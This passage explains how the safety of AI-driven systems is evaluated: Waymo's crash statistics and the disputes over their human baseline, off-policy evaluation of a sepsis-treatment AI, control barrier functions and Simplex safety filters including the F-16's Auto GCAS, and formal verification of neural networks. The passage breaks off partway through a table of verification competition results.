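Waymo has now collected more driverless miles than was assumed possible in most of these calculations. According to Waymo's safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

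| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Chance could hardly explain the difference between 3 serious crashes and an expected 58, even though 3 is a small number. By the statistical method Waymo uses for its 95% confidence intervals, a count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8. If the expected 58 is right, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. The reduction also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

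Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), which covers 56.7 million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), has since reached a similar conclusion. It counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That rate, 1.28 per million miles, is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. For crashes with injuries, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

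Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. It has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumed no deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymos. Several vehicles collided in San Francisco, a motorcyclist in Arizona hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road, and a pedestrian died in a crash in Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

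The crashes in San Francisco and Arizona seem to fall within the 271 million miles. With two events, the upper limit is 6.3/n, or about 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is twice the national rate for human drivers. The lower limit is about 0.13, an eighth of the human rate. The comparison is rough because one figure counts fatal crashes and the other counts deaths. Still, the range includes rates both far below the human rate and well above it.

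All of this evidence concerns Waymo. Its competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) adds that Tesla redacts most of the important information in its crash reports.

### Disputes over the human baseline

The average human driver in these comparisons is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and may be driving an old car without automatic braking. Waymo argues that this is the right baseline for measuring its service's effect on existing traffic. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a different baseline, but no public data give taxi drivers' crashes and mileage separately. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a comparison of insurance claims covering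 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for the newest human-driven cars. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the difference, though the comparison does not isolate sober and attentive drivers.

Federal researchers estimate that human drivers also do not report to the police about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries. Waymo has to report almost everything, so it raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%, so most of the reduction does not depend on it. The national estimate may still be wrong for particular cities. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favourable to its cars.

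Teoh and colleagues addressed the same problem by reading the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asking whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They judged that only 22% met this test. However, the companies' descriptions leave things out. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar test and compared its answers with other fields in the federal reports. The reports named a police agency in 512 crashes, but the model classed 240 of these as not reportable, nearly always because the description never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues may have missed some reportable crashes for the same reason, but they would have had to miss more than two thirds of all such crashes for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

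The changing rules also make raw crash counts hard to interpret. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in the part of 2026 that the Los Angeles Times examined. The fleet was growing quickly, and more than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury. The newspaper notes that Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall must be because, in June 2025, the federal regulator stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents.

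There is also a dispute about how to account for where the cars drive. Crashes are more frequent in dense districts, so Waymo adjusts the human crash rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. Teoh and colleagues used the rate for the whole urban area. This may partly explain why they found only 35% fewer reportable crashes in San Francisco, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures also measure different outcomes. Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day or includes driving on motorways or in heavy snow.

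### Empty cars and the question of fault

Driverless cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. In Jang's data, 28% of the more severe crashes involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. This is a good reason to doubt that empty cars explain the whole result, but some of the reduction in injuries probably comes from carrying fewer people.

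Waymo's figures include crashes regardless of who caused them. A journalist at Understanding AI looked into the causes by reading Waymo's reports of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In 12 more, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12 someone crashed into a moving one. The Santa Monica collision with the nine-year-old girl was the only case in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and might plausibly have been at fault.

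Waymo wrote the reports, so they could understate its cars' mistakes, such as braking so abruptly that other drivers cannot stop in time. But Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, and that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did. Jang found a similar result across the driverless industry using the recorded points of contact, which leave less room for interpretation than a written description. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind (95% confidence interval 5 to 23), whereas the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

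Most of the mistakes that Understanding AI found involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for motorways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. A car swerving round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing hit the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out such crashes because police data on human drivers do not count vehicles that were not hit. Leaving them out for both sides is fair, but if driverless cars cause such crashes more often than people do, the published figures will not show it.

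### New software and new cities

The 271 million miles combine results from many versions of Waymo's software, because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. An update can introduce a fault that miles driven on earlier versions could not have exposed. Waymo (2026) put its total at just over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, one unchanged version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles, so waiting for each version to build up its own record would be impractical.

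Developers have sometimes pointed to trends instead, such as a fall in disengagements (occasions when a test driver has to take over). Zhao and colleagues consider these trends useful for planning but unsuitable as evidence of safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that reliability does not always improve from one version to the next, so each version needs some road testing.

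How much new testing a version needs depends on how confident assessors are that it is no worse than the last one. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, assessors with 99% confidence may need no new test miles if the old version has a long enough clean record, but at 80% confidence some new testing is always necessary. Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version increases the miles the new one needs, because it suggests that the old version was almost perfect. If it was, the new version could easily be worse, and under the least favourable assumptions it is. Approval of an update must therefore rest partly on what has changed and why the change should be harmless.

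The same mathematics applies when a fleet moves to a new city. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, a distance over which human drivers would have had about two such crashes. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of recording none. The IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, but this evidence is just as weak, because according to Collision Repair Mag it rested on only about 555,000 miles, enough for two or three reportable crashes. Results from other cities make a good record in Atlanta more likely, to the extent that those cities have similar streets, weather and drivers.

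### What simulation can add

Developers can simulate far more miles than they can drive in road tests, and they can run each new version through the same dangerous situations. Simulation is most useful for finding faults, because engineers can examine a simulated crash and decide whether it could happen on a real street. Using simulation to show that a car has a low crash rate is harder, because the simulator would have to present each situation about as often as it occurs in real traffic, the simulated road users would have to react as people do, and the simulated sensors would have to make the same mistakes as real ones.

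*TeraSim* (2025) describes an experiment that ran the planning software from Autoware, an open-source driving system, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. The researchers measured 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate they gave for human drivers. But they gave the software the exact position of every road user and the state of every traffic light, so the test could expose faults in planning but could not show whether the car would have detected a pedestrian. The result also did not establish that Autoware would crash at that rate on real roads. Supporting that claim would require comparing the simulator's predictions with real driving, for example by checking whether it produces emergency braking and near misses as often as they occur on the same streets.

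To estimate how its software would affect deaths, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced a driver who had been responding to someone else. The study is useful evidence that the software avoids common human errors. It cannot show how often the software would cause fatal crashes of a kind that human drivers do not have, because the sample included no such crashes.

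### Testing medical advice without following it

Waymo's crashes at least result from its own software's decisions. The AI Clinician, which advises doctors on sepsis, has no comparable record because its developers only estimated its results from the records of past patients, a method called off-policy evaluation. Burton and colleagues explain that the ideal would be on-policy evaluation, in which doctors follow the software's advice for some patients and give others standard treatment.

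A common method of doing this gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the advice. For each patient, the weight is

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the treatment the patient received in state sₜ, π is the probability that the software would have chosen it, and μ is the probability that the doctors would. The sign ∏ means the values for successive decisions are multiplied. The average of the patients' outcomes, weighted this way, estimates the result of following the software.

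If the software always recommends a single combination of doses, one departure from its advice reduces a patient's weight in the estimate to zero. Suppose doctors chose the recommended combination 20% of the time, independently at each decision. They would match the advice for five decisions in a row, or 20 hours of treatment, for only 0.032% of patients, which is about five people in a set as large as the AI Clinician's 17,083 training records. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on whether those five survived. If doctors never gave the recommended doses to patients in a particular state, the records contain no evidence about that advice.

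More records would reduce this problem but would not remove a bias in the comparison. The method treats all patients in the same recorded state as equivalent and the doctors' choices among them as random. But doctors choose treatments partly from what they see at the bedside. Suppose they give high doses of vasopressors mainly to patients who look sicker than their recorded measurements suggest. More of those patients will die, and the calculation will attribute the extra deaths to the drug. Software that recommended lower doses would then look better than it was. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had generally received, so this kind of error could affect its main recommendation. The direction of the error would depend on what the records left out.

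Only a trial in which doctors acted on the advice could settle the matter, and Burton and colleagues doubt that one would be possible. Bad advice could seriously harm a patient, and doctors and nurses may refuse to follow recommendations they consider unwise. A trial that allowed them to refuse would be closer to how a hospital would use the system, but it would test their judgement together with the software's advice, so it would not show how safe the advice is on its own.

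## Safety filters from control theory

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with regulating machines, offers a mathematical way to build the simple, verifiable safeguards that Bloomfield and Rushby want around learned components. A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and changes any that would take the system into a state from which no available action could prevent harm. The controller may be a neural network or a human pilot, and engineers can verify the filter without knowing how the controller works.

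Safety filters are attractive for software that changes often. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can update the controller without verifying the filter again. They add that a filter should increase confidence in a system but cannot replace all confidence in the controller.

### States, dynamics and safe sets

The state of a system is a list of numbers that, together with the actions chosen from now on, determines what the system will do. For a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle, two numbers are enough: the distance d and the speed v. The dynamics are the equations that describe how the state changes:

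dd/dt = −v and dv/dt = −u

Here u is the braking deceleration, and a negative u means the car accelerates. For a general system with state x, engineers write dx/dt = f(x, u). A feedback controller measures the current state and uses it to choose u.

Much of classical control theory is about stability. A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, as a car on cruise control returns to its set speed after a hill. But a car can hold a stable 20 m/s all the way into a wall. Safety depends on a different property, forward invariance. A set S of states is forward invariant if a system that starts in S stays there:

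x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

Engineers cannot simply take S to be every state in which the car has not yet hit anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It has not crashed, but no driver could now prevent the crash. The safe set is smaller and contains only the states from which some available action can keep the system out of harm. A car whose brakes can deliver a deceleration b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop, so its safe set consists of the states in which

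h = d − v²/2b ≥ 0

The number h is the distance that would remain between the car and the obstacle after an emergency stop.

### The barrier condition

To keep the car in the safe set, a filter has to limit how fast h falls. One option is to forbid any fall at all. For this car, dh/dt = −v + vu/b, so that rule would require full braking whenever the car moved towards an obstacle, even one a kilometre away. The opposite option is to do nothing until h reaches zero and then brake as hard as possible. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition that lies between these extremes. In its simplest form it is

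dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. When the car has plenty of room, h may fall quickly. As h gets smaller, the permitted rate of fall shrinks with it. A quantity that obeys this condition never falls faster than exponential decay, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). If h starts above zero, it therefore stays above zero, and the safe set is forward invariant. Engineers call h a control barrier function if some available action satisfies the condition in every state.

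The filter then solves a small optimisation problem, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives in its current standard form:

minimise (u − u_proposed)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits of the brakes and engine

If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest action that does. Ames and colleagues applied the method to simulated adaptive cruise control, where the aim is to hold a set speed without getting too close to the vehicle ahead. They made the safe distance a hard constraint and allowed the optimisation to deviate from the set speed to meet it.

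### A car 50 metres from an obstacle

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the obstacle is 50 metres ahead and the brakes can deliver 6 m/s². An emergency stop would take 33.3 metres, so h is 16.7 metres. With α at 1 per second, the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ b(1 − αh/v) = 6 × (1 − 16.7/20) = 1 m/s²

If the driving software commands the car to hold its speed, the filter brakes gently at 1 m/s² instead. If the software keeps issuing the same command, the minimum braking rises to about 3.9 m/s² after one second and 4.9 m/s² after two, and the car never reaches the obstacle.

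Small changes in the assumptions alter the first figure considerably.

| Change to the example | Minimum braking at 50 metres |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 m/s² |
| α is 0.5 per second | 3.5 m/s² |
| α is 2 per second | None: the car may accelerate at up to 4.0 m/s² |
| The sensors overestimate the distance by 5 metres | None: the car may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s² |
| The distance is right, but the filter subtracts 5 metres as a margin | 2.5 m/s² |
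| The filter assumes that the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |

The choice of α mostly affects driving style. A high value lets the car approach fast and brake late, while a low value makes it slow down early. In the model, the car avoids the obstacle either way.

An error in the distance is more serious. If the sensors place the obstacle at 55 metres, the filter calculates that h is 21.7 metres and permits the car to speed up. It then does exactly what its designers proved it would do, but with the wrong distance. It keeps d + 5 above v²/2b, so when the real distance reaches zero the car can still be moving at up to

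v = √(2 × 6 × 5) ≈ 7.7 m/s

If the driving software went as fast as the filter allowed from the start, the car would hit the obstacle at about 7.1 m/s. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the state is estimated. A margin of 5 metres would have prevented this collision, but engineers need a bound on the sensor error to choose a margin, and that bound is hard to establish for a learned detector. When the sensors are right, the margin also makes the car brake harder than necessary, at 2.5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s².

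### Other ways to build a filter

Finding h was easy for one car and one stationary obstacle. For more complicated systems, engineers can calculate the safe set by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. They choose a function φ(x) that is negative in harmful states, such as the distance to the obstacle, and define

V(x) = the highest value that any control strategy can guarantee for the minimum of φ from now on

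A state is safe if V is zero or more. For the car, the best strategy is full braking and the minimum distance occurs when it has stopped, so V is the same as h. In general, engineers start with V = φ and work backwards in time through the equation

∂V/∂t + min{0, maxᵤ ∇V · f(x, u)} = 0

The maximum selects the best action in each state, and the zero ensures that the calculation counts any harm that occurs along the way. Engineers can also include an opponent who always makes the worst possible move, which is useful when another vehicle might swerve. For the given model, the method finds the largest possible safe set, so a filter that uses this set never has to intervene earlier than necessary.

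The drawback is the size of the calculation. Computers usually solve the equation on a grid. With 100 values for each variable, a grid for distance and speed has 10,000 points, and a grid for six variables has a trillion. The collision-avoidance table that Christensen and colleagues compressed into a neural network comes from a related method and has the same problem. Even the simplified horizontal version they used fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second to keep the table manageable.

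A predictive safety filter avoids calculating the whole safe set. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) says that such filters rely on model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly uses a model to plan a short way ahead. The filter looks for a plan that starts with the proposed action, or one close to it, and ends in a small set of states that engineers know to be safe. A car's plan might be to continue for a tenth of a second and then brake to a halt in its lane. The filter carries out the first step and stores the rest. If it cannot find a new plan at the next step, it follows the stored one.

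Hobbs and colleagues note that even a neural network can propose these backup plans, provided that a simpler program simulates each one and rejects any that fail. However, the vehicle's computer must run these simulations many times a second, and their predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. A program that checks a plan only at certain instants can also miss a collision that would happen between checks.

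The Simplex architecture is simpler still. Computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it as a way to use complex software without trusting it. A monitor tracks the system's state, and when it nears the edge of the safe set, a switch transfers control to a basic controller that engineers have verified. In the braking example, the car would hold 20 m/s for another 0.8 seconds and then brake at 6 m/s² until it stopped, whereas the barrier filter would have begun to slow it immediately.

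Engineers can verify such a switch more easily than an optimisation. But passengers may find sudden full braking unpleasant, and a system near the boundary can switch rapidly between its two controllers, which wears out the machinery. Designers can prevent this rapid switching by keeping the backup controller active until some condition is met, though the system then spends longer away from its normal task. ASTM has published a standard for using this architecture in unmanned aircraft, which gives developers a possible route to certification.

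### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best field evidence for safety filters comes from a piloted fighter aircraft. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16s in late 2014. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain and carries out the manoeuvre if the path comes too close to the ground. This is a Simplex design in which the pilot takes the place of the complex software.

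In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 such saves, involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and reports that more than 600 F-16s are fitted with it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Neither page has a date, so the laboratory's count may be older. Both organisations helped develop the system and have an interest in its reputation, but a case like the one in Arizona is convincing by itself, because an unconscious pilot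 could not have pulled up in time.

Calculating the system's success rate would require the number of ground collisions that happened despite it, as well as the number of saves. A good test would compare collisions per flying hour before and after its introduction. The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The 12 saves are consistent with a large benefit but cannot confirm that estimate.

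The designers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, the second was that it not interfere with the pilot, and the third was that it prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, because pilots can switch it off. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough to make them do so.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, to find out when an intervention by the system would be a nuisance. From the results, the designers decided that an intervention is not a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would leave the aircraft just scraping the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. Pilots who have to fly very low can also select a mode with smaller buffers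 and less protection.

Auto GCAS does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when it detects a fault in a subsystem it depends on. A navigation fault might otherwise cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Leaving the pilot in charge is a sensible response to such a fault, but that isn't possible in a driverless car. The F-16's task is also easier, because the ground stays still and is mapped before takeoff, whereas a car has to detect a pedestrian with its own sensors.

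### A filter with its own obstacle detector

One answer is to give the filter a separate detector that engineers can verify. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its program groups the laser points by simple geometry and uses no learned component. Given a working sensor, it is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

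y ≥ kx + c

where k and c depend on the sensor and the program. The taller an obstacle is, the farther away the program can guarantee to find it. This sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned software misses an obstacle, the filter brakes the car to a halt.

The guarantee applies only to obstacles tall enough to satisfy the inequality, so a person lying in the road may not be covered until the car is quite close. The filter does not identify what an obstacle is or whether it is in the car's path, so it may stop for something harmless in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex reduces this problem by letting the filter use the learned software's estimate of where the lanes are. For an obstacle in the next lane, the filter merely releases the accelerator.

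Using an unverified estimate inside a verified filter would normally defeat the purpose of verifying the filter. Bansal and colleagues prove that the filter keeps its original guarantee if the estimate is correct and neither the estimate nor the obstacle detector depends on the other. When both lane detection and obstacle detection fail, the new design, Synergistic Simplex, is riskier than the old one, Perception Simplex. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a lane fault has a 20% chance of causing a dangerous plan directly and a 40% chance of disabling the filter, while an obstacle fault has a 50% chance of causing a dangerous plan if nothing stops it. With both faults present, the model gives a 20% chance of a dangerous plan for Perception Simplex, 36% for Synergistic Simplex and 60% for the learned software alone.

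In a simulator, the researchers made the learned software miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its actions from a run in which the road was empty. They ran each design ten times. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned software crashed every time, but there were no crashes with either filter. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex completed the route only once because it kept stopping unnecessarily. Synergistic Simplex completed it seven times.

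The second half of the design sends information about the obstacle back to the learned software so that it can plan a new route. Bansal and colleagues could not test this with the same driving software. In a different simulator, the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

Ten runs without a crash are very weak evidence of reliability, since a car with a 25% chance of crashing on each run would still complete all ten about one time in 18. The case for the filter therefore rests mainly on the proof, which assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But their lane and obstacle detectors use the same cameras and lidar, so low sun or heavy rain could cause errors in both at once, and the guarantee would not apply. The guarantee also doesn't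 cover a pedestrian who steps into the road, and Bansal and colleagues describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

### Wrong models and impossible demands

Even with perfect sensors, a filter can fail if its model of the vehicle is wrong. Suppose the road in the braking example is slippery and the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s², while the filter's model still uses 6. The car needs all 50 metres to stop, so it should brake fully at once. The filter commands only 1 m/s² at first, and by the time it commands full braking, the car can no longer stop in time. If the driving software does not slow the car on its own, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

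*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that some protection can survive an imperfect model. When disturbances act on the system, it may leave the original safe set but remains within a somewhat larger one. If disturbances make h fall at most δ metres per second faster than the model predicts, a system that starts in the safe set obeys

h ≥ −δ/α

With δ at 2 m/s and α at 1 per second, the car might end up 2 metres beyond where it should have stopped. Engineers can add those 2 metres to the required distance in advance, but this works only if they know δ and the brakes can still slow the car as hard as the filter requires, which the slippery road prevents.

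Sometimes no action satisfies all the constraints. If a car has to brake at 5 m/s² or more to avoid an obstacle, but at 3 m/s² or less to avoid being hit by the lorry behind, the optimisation has no solution. A poor choice of h can have the same effect with only one obstacle. If an engineer uses the distance d instead of d − v²/2b, and α is 1 per second, the barrier condition becomes v ≤ d. A car at 20 m/s satisfies this condition until it is 20 metres from the obstacle, and then has to slow down faster than its brakes allow.

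*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that engineers can use in advance to find the states in which a solution exists. The tests are for linear systems, in which the state changes in proportion to the state and the action. They are useful for many aircraft models but do not cover the general problem.

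When a system cannot satisfy all its constraints, someone has to decide which one it should break, because the mathematics does not determine the choice. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft system that copies a human pilot by dealing with the most critical danger first. It may climb to avoid the ground even if that takes it into forbidden airspace. This ranking is easy to defend, but it would be harder to rank a collision with a cyclist ahead against one with a lorry behind.

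### Caution and the lack of a safe fallback

A filter can also keep a vehicle safe yet prevent it from doing its job. For example, a delivery robot may be heading straight for a goal on the far side of a pillar. The filter removes the part of each movement that would take the robot into the pillar, and nothing in the original command points sideways, so the robot stops in front of it. Control theorists call this stopping point an undesired equilibrium. If the equilibrium is stable, a small push to one side will not free the robot. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these equilibria and two other side effects (paths that run off without limit and paths that repeat in a loop).

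On a city street, excessive caution comes mainly from allowing for what other people might do. No sensor can measure the distance to a pedestrian hidden behind a van, so a filter that considers only detected obstacles will let a car pass the van at any speed. The designers could make the filter assume that someone is about to step out. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² of braking used earlier for the residential street, a car that must be able to stop within 6 metres can do about 14 mph. If the pedestrian might appear only 2 metres ahead, the limit is about 6 mph, which is very slow for driving past a row of parked cars. The filter can enforce whichever assumption the designers choose, but they have to base that choice on something other than control theory, possibly traffic law.

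All these methods also need a safe state for the system to end up in. For a car or a helicopter-like drone, engineers usually choose a standstill. An ordinary aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circle that it can fly repeatedly without hitting anything. The circle is safe only while the fuel lasts, which is why they include fuel in the state of a similar spacecraft example. Stopping can be unsafe on the ground too. The Waymo that halted on a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge was in a state that a simple filter would classify as safe, but the traffic around it created a danger. Engineers could add that traffic to the model, but they would then have to predict how other drivers react to a stationary car.

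### Harms without equations

Every method described so far starts with an equation for how the state changes. That equation is simple and well tested for a braking car, but no comparable equation exists for many of the harms that AI can cause. Ullrich and colleagues point out that control theory's tools were made for systems with explicit mathematical descriptions and do not transfer directly to AI in general. They propose reinterpreting ideas such as stability for learned systems, an approach they call "data control".

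Safety filters from control theory are hard to apply to the AI Clinician, which recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. A program could easily block certain recommendations, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure, but such a rule checks only one dose at a time. To find the safe set, engineers would have to know which conditions a patient could still survive with some sequence of treatments, and nobody can calculate this the way they can calculate a stopping distance. The AI Clinician does contain a model of how patients move from one state to another. However, that model comes from the same hospital records as the recommendations, so a filter that used it would repeat any error caused by what the records leave out.

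The software also has no equivalent of the brakes, since neither a high dose nor a low one is a safe default. It can withhold a recommendation, but then the doctor has to decide how to treat the patient without one.

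## Bounding the errors of learned perception

A safety filter can allow for sensor errors with a margin, but only if engineers know how large the errors can be. They have two main ways to obtain such a limit for a learned detector. Formal verification proves that a network's output stays within a given range for every input in a stated set. Conformal prediction measures the network's errors on a sample and calculates a limit that most future errors should fall within.

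### Proving a property of a network

Suppose a network f estimates the distance to an obstacle from a picture x₀, and the true distance is d. An engineer might try to prove that

|f(x) − d| ≤ E for every picture x in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε

Here ε is the largest permitted change in a pixel's brightness and E is the largest acceptable error in metres. For a network that sorts pictures into classes, the usual property is that the correct class keeps the highest score. Testing cannot establish either property, because even a small picture has thousands of pixels, and their changes can combine in too many ways to try them all.

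A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how a proof works:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), f = 30 + 2a + 2b

Let x be a change in the picture's overall brightness, from −1 to 1. The obstacle is 30 metres away, and the engineer wants to prove that the estimated distance never exceeds 33 metres.

The simplest method, bound propagation, carries the range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so f is at most 30 + 2 + 2 = 34. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows a and b to both equal 1, which would require x to be positive and negative at once.

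Branch-and-bound removes the slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x is zero or more, b is 0 and f is at most 32. If x is zero or less, a is 0 and f is also at most 32. The property therefore holds, and the largest error is 2 metres. If one of the cases had still failed, the program would have split it again or searched it for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the limit.

Tighter bounds reduce the need to split. Over this range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so a + b ≤ 1 and f ≤ 32 without any splitting. In larger networks such straight-line bounds are usually somewhat loose, and splitting on each neuron that might be either zero or positive can double the number of cases.

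### From ACAS Xu to larger networks

The best-known early success concerned ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the collision-avoidance system that Christensen and colleagues studied. A prototype stored its advice in 45 small neural networks, each with five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and 300 neurons in six layers. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presented a program that could check properties of these networks. One such property is that the system must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

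*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the program extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. It lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a neuron into two cases only when repair fails. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Christensen and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the network.

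Programs have improved greatly since then. Researchers compare them in a yearly competition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. PyRAT, one of the three, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 queries.

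In the main track, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries (94%). It combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors. The table gives its results on six of the 24 sets of queries.

| Task | Numbers in the input | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, camera moved slightly | 5,376 | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
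| Small pictures in 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
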